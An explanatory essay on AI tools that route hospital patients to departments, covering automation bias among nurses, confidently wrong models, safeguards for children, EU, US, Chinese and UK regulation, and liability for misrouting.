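The receiving department is the last chance to correct a routing mistake. A dermatologist will usually recognise a patient who needs the allergy clinic, but a doctor may not always notice that a patient is in the wrong clinic, and an appointment days away is too late for testicular torsion. Doctors should be able to transfer a patient the same day without a new fee or another queue. They should also report the correction to whoever maintains the model, or later patients will be misrouted in the same way.

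### When people accept a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A busy nurse can agree with one click, but to disagree she has to reread the complaint and choose another clinic. At the invented hospital, she would also be right 93.6% of the time if she approved every suggestion without reading it. Even at three minutes a case, she would see an emergency the model had missed only about once every two shifts, so she could easily stop expecting one.

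In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of wrong AI advice on diagnosis. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others, although all 44 had been trained to use AI.

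No group worked without advice, so some of that gap may be due to correct advice helping the other group. The trial was also small, and its doctors were diagnosing written cases, not checking bookings. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a trained professional will spot a mistake that is presented confidently.

The PreA trial seems more reassuring, because a program could barely distinguish the doctors' notes on PreA's users from their notes on other patients. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not simply adopt PreA's output. They also compared the notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment separately and found no significant difference.

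That conclusion is too strong. To measure automation bias, researchers need to know which suggestions were wrong and how often doctors followed them. The PreA analysis only compared whole groups of notes, and most of those notes presumably followed reasonable suggestions.

The notes were also weak evidence because, in the sample that the researchers compared with PreA's reports, doctors had left between about 24% and 31% of the relevant entries blank. The doctors read each report on the patient's phone, which was meant to stop them copying it, so a doctor who accepted PreA's diagnosis would have written it in their own words. Of the 111 doctors, 63 said they valued its diagnostic suggestions. Perhaps the suggestions mostly confirmed what the doctors already thought, but it's impossible to tell from the notes.

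The same result is also evidence against a large benefit, because the notes should have looked different if PreA had greatly improved diagnoses or choices of tests. The finding is best read as showing no large, consistent change in what doctors wrote. It provides little evidence about a nurse with an "accept" button, who can adopt a suggestion without writing anything.

A hospital can measure automation bias directly by adding invented complaints, each paired with a deliberately wrong suggestion, to the nurses' work and counting how many of those suggestions they approve. It can also use data it already has to compare the model's error rate with the rate at which nurses overrule it. If the model is wrong 6.4% of the time and nurses overrule it 2% of the time, they are correcting less than a third of its mistakes, even if every change is right. Staff should know about the checks in advance,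 and the hospital should use the results to improve the screen or the staffing, in keeping with the non-punitive culture that Fekonja and colleagues recommend.

Another remedy is to hide the model's suggestion until the nurse has chosen a department. This keeps the nurse's judgement independent but loses most of the time the model would save, so it makes sense mainly for high-risk groups and for a random sample of other patients.

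### When the model is confidently wrong

Chow's rule and similar methods pass a case to a person when the model's confidence is low. They fail when the complaint looks ordinary. Suppose 1,000 teenage boys type "stomach ache, been sick twice", and three of them have testicular torsion. A well-calibrated model would put the chance of an emergency at 0.3%. In the earlier example, a nurse reviews only cases above 0.5%, so the program would book all 1,000 boys into a clinic, leaving the three with torsion in danger even though the model's probability was correct.

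A nurse who read the same five words would have little more to go on, but asking a question would help far more. Suppose 90% of boys with torsion would say yes if asked about pain in a testicle, and 1% of the others would. About 13 of the 1,000 boys would then say yes, and their average risk of torsion would be about 21%. The risk for those who said no would fall to about 0.03%.

A model can also be confident and wrong because it has learnt a hospital's bad habit or because the booking form has cut off half the complaint. Checking a random sample of confident cases helps to find these errors. If the invented hospital sent uncertain cases to nurses, 9,000 confident ones would remain each day, including 16 missed emergencies. Reviewing 1% of these 9,000 cases would take four and a half hours a day and find about one missed emergency a week. That is far too few to protect patients, but several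 months of reviews could reveal a pattern.

### What children need

The first question in a routing tool should be the patient's age. "She has a fever and won't eat" means something different for a three-week-old than for a nine-year-old, and a parent may not think to mention the child's age. Asking for a date of birth is safer than asking for an age, because the program can calculate the age in days and nobody can confuse months with years. The age then determines the next questions, the available clinics and the threshold for urgent care.

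For the youngest babies, some symptoms should bypass the model. British clinical guidance treats a temperature of 38°C or more in a baby under three months as a sign of high risk, so a booking tool should send that baby for urgent assessment whatever else the parent types. For other complaints in infants, a nurse could speak to the parent. These calls would take 25 hours a day if 5% of the 10,000 patients are infants, and 150 hours at a children's hospital where infants make up 30%, so such a hospital might let parents book vaccinations and planned check-ups without a call.

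Parents also notice changes that are hard to describe on a form, such as an odd cry or a child who is "not himself". They need a button that lets them reach a nurse because they are worried, without choosing a symptom from a list. Some will use it to jump the queue, but the nurse can send them back to the ordinary booking page after a short conversation. When no nurse is on duty, the button should connect parents to emergency advice, not to the model.

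Older children need a way to answer the tool's questions themselves. If his mother is typing the answers, a 14-year-old boy may not tell her that his testicle hurts, so the tool could suggest that she hand him the phone for a few private questions.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover routing?

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its heaviest duties for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. These include handling emergency calls, dispatching emergency services and "emergency healthcare patient triage". The list does not explicitly mention choosing an outpatient department.

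The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, is the best official guide to which AI systems count as high-risk. It classes software that prioritises patients in emergency departments as high-risk, along with chatbots that trigger emergency medical services. It does not include software for scheduling medical appointments, partly because such software "does not relate to life-threatening emergencies".

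Department routing lies somewhere between these examples. A program that only chooses between dermatology and allergy is close to appointment scheduling, while one that tells a man with a tight chest to call an ambulance is much closer to the emergency chatbot. A supplier might therefore leave out emergency advice to avoid the high-risk label, which would make the tool more dangerous.

Splitting the product in two probably wouldn't avoid the high-risk label, since the draft guidelines treat linked components with a shared high-risk purpose as one system. Having a nurse approve each suggestion wouldn't avoid it either, because the Commission regards human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems. The exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks would be hard to claim for a tool whose advice decides whether a patient goes to emergency care.

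Another high-risk category covers decisions about who is eligible for essential public services, including health care. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page excludes systems that only identify who should assess an application. By analogy, a tool that chooses which department sees a patient should also be excluded. The analogy would not extend to a public hospital's tool that refused some patients a specialist appointment.

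All this could change, because the guidelines are a non-binding draft. The final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

### What the oversight duty requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the law requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

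The article requires oversight to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It doesn't require a nurse to confirm every booking, so a combination of red-flag rules, selective review and a stop button might be enough. It also doesn't require anyone to measure how often staff accept wrong suggestions. This is a weakness, because a warning on the screen can make a nurse aware of automation bias without giving her time to resist it. The hospital, not the supplier that designs the screen, decides how many cases she has to check in an hour.

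Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. He says people don't always judge an AI system's decisions well, partly because it can be unclear how the system reached them.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses on the Act's own list, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems covered by product laws, such as those on medical devices.

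For tools already in use by the relevant date, the duties will generally apply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in some public hospitals, must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A hospital that waited for the law to require oversight could therefore run a routing tool for years before any of these duties applied.

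### When routing software is a medical device

Whether existing EU medical device law covers a routing tool depends mainly on what the manufacturer says the software is for. *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025), from the MDCG, a group representing the EU's member states, says that appointment-scheduling systems are not in themselves medical devices, but that software is one if it uses a patient's own data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment. A tool that lists suspected diseases before naming a department would therefore probably count as a device. The case for excluding a tool that only books clinic appointments is stronger.

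Under the guidance, whether software counts as a medical device does not depend on the risk from a malfunction. The manufacturer considers that risk only afterwards, when it puts the device into a class. Under Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

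A literal reading of Rule 11 could put a routing device that might miss testicular torsion in class III, since losing a testicle is irreversible. The guidance softens this with a test of whether such harm is "reasonably likely" if the information is wrong. A manufacturer could argue that such harm is not reasonably likely for a tool that mostly books patients with rashes and sore knees, but the argument is weaker for one that advises patients with chest pain.

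A device's class also affects how the AI Act applies to it. The Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, which generally means class IIa or above. RAPS's *MedCon* (2026) describes a proposal to put software in class I by default, with exceptions. If it passed, some routing tools could drop out of the high-risk category, though emergency triage would stay in it because the Act lists it separately. The change isn't imminent, since the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU (2026).

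### The United States, China and the United Kingdom

American law exempts some decision-support software from medical device regulation, but only if it advises health professionals who can check the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify. However, the Food and Drug Administration said in a 2022 policy on device software that it did not intend to enforce device requirements on programs that use a symptom questionnaire to recommend a suitable type of health care facility. A tool that recommends a hospital department is similar, so a simple one might reach patients without the agency's review, though this would be much less likely for a tool that claimed to diagnose heart attacks.

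Whether China regulates a routing tool as a medical device depends largely on the data the tool analyses. Under classification principles that the country's medical products regulator issued in 2021, AI software generally counts as a medical device if it analyses data from medical devices, such as scans, for a medical purpose. Software that analyses other information, including a patient's own description of their symptoms, does not. A typical Chinese routing tool therefore seems to fall outside device regulation, regardless of the risk that it will miss emergencies. That could change if the tool also used blood pressure readings from a kiosk.

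The National Health Commission's 2024 guide encourages hospitals to use AI for outpatient guidance, but it describes possible uses and sets no limit on how many emergencies a system may miss. Separate rules from 2022 forbid AI from replacing doctors in online consultations. These rules protect patients once a consultation begins, but a program that only chooses the department may have finished by then.

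British rules could discourage suppliers from making symptom checkers safer, because a product that checks for dangerous conditions could face more regulation than one that only names a destination. *Appendix 1* of the government's guidance on medical software says that a symptom checker is unlikely to be a medical device if it only directs people to suitable care, such as a GP or A&E, but may be one if it lets users filter conditions by red flag or severity. Those that count as devices are in class I, or class IIa if they allow "direct diagnosis".

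NHS clinical safety standards partly fill this gap because they also apply to health software that is not a medical device. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use the software. Both require a record of hazards and a qualified clinician responsible for safety. For a routing tool, the hazards should include a missed stroke, an incorrect age recorded for a baby and a nurse approving a bad suggestion.

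### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose a program books a boy with testicular torsion into gastroenterology, a nurse approves the booking in ten seconds, and he loses the testicle. His family would most likely sue the hospital, since it chose the tool and offered it to patients. The English case *Darnley v Croydon* (2018) suggests how a court might reason. A receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, though a nurse would have seen him within about half an hour. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held that the hospital had a duty not to give misleading information about waiting times, including through staff without clinical training.

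That case did not involve a program, but it would be odd if a hospital could avoid the duty by replacing the receptionist with a chatbot. A notice saying that the advice is "for reference only" may not help the hospital much if the same screen has a booking button.

China's Civil Code makes a hospital liable when a patient is harmed during diagnosis or treatment and the hospital or its staff are at fault. It is less clear whether choosing a department before the visit counts as diagnosis or treatment. A claim would be easier if a doctor had also missed the problem, but the software's part in delaying care might then get little attention.

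The supplier may be liable too. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product, whether or not it is a medical device, and applies to products sold after December 9, 2026. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume either if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A supplier might be responsible if an update stopped the program from recognising a red flag, and the hospital might be responsible if it ignored a warning not to use the program for infants.

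Proving that the mistake caused the harm can be difficult. The chance of saving the testicle drops within hours of the pain starting, so a boy whose parents used the tool after two hours would have a strong case. If they had waited 20 hours, he might have lost the testicle even with correct routing.

The nurse's responsibility is the hardest to judge. She could have rejected the booking, but if the hospital gave her 120 suggestions an hour, most of the responsibility should lie with the people who set that pace. A nurse who had plenty of time to read a clear description of testicular pain and ignored it would have less of an excuse.

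To sort any of this out, the hospital should keep a record of every booking that includes the patient's exact words, the model version, the suggestion and its probability, any rule that fired, and what the nurse saw and changed. It should also name, before launch, the person who can switch the tool off.
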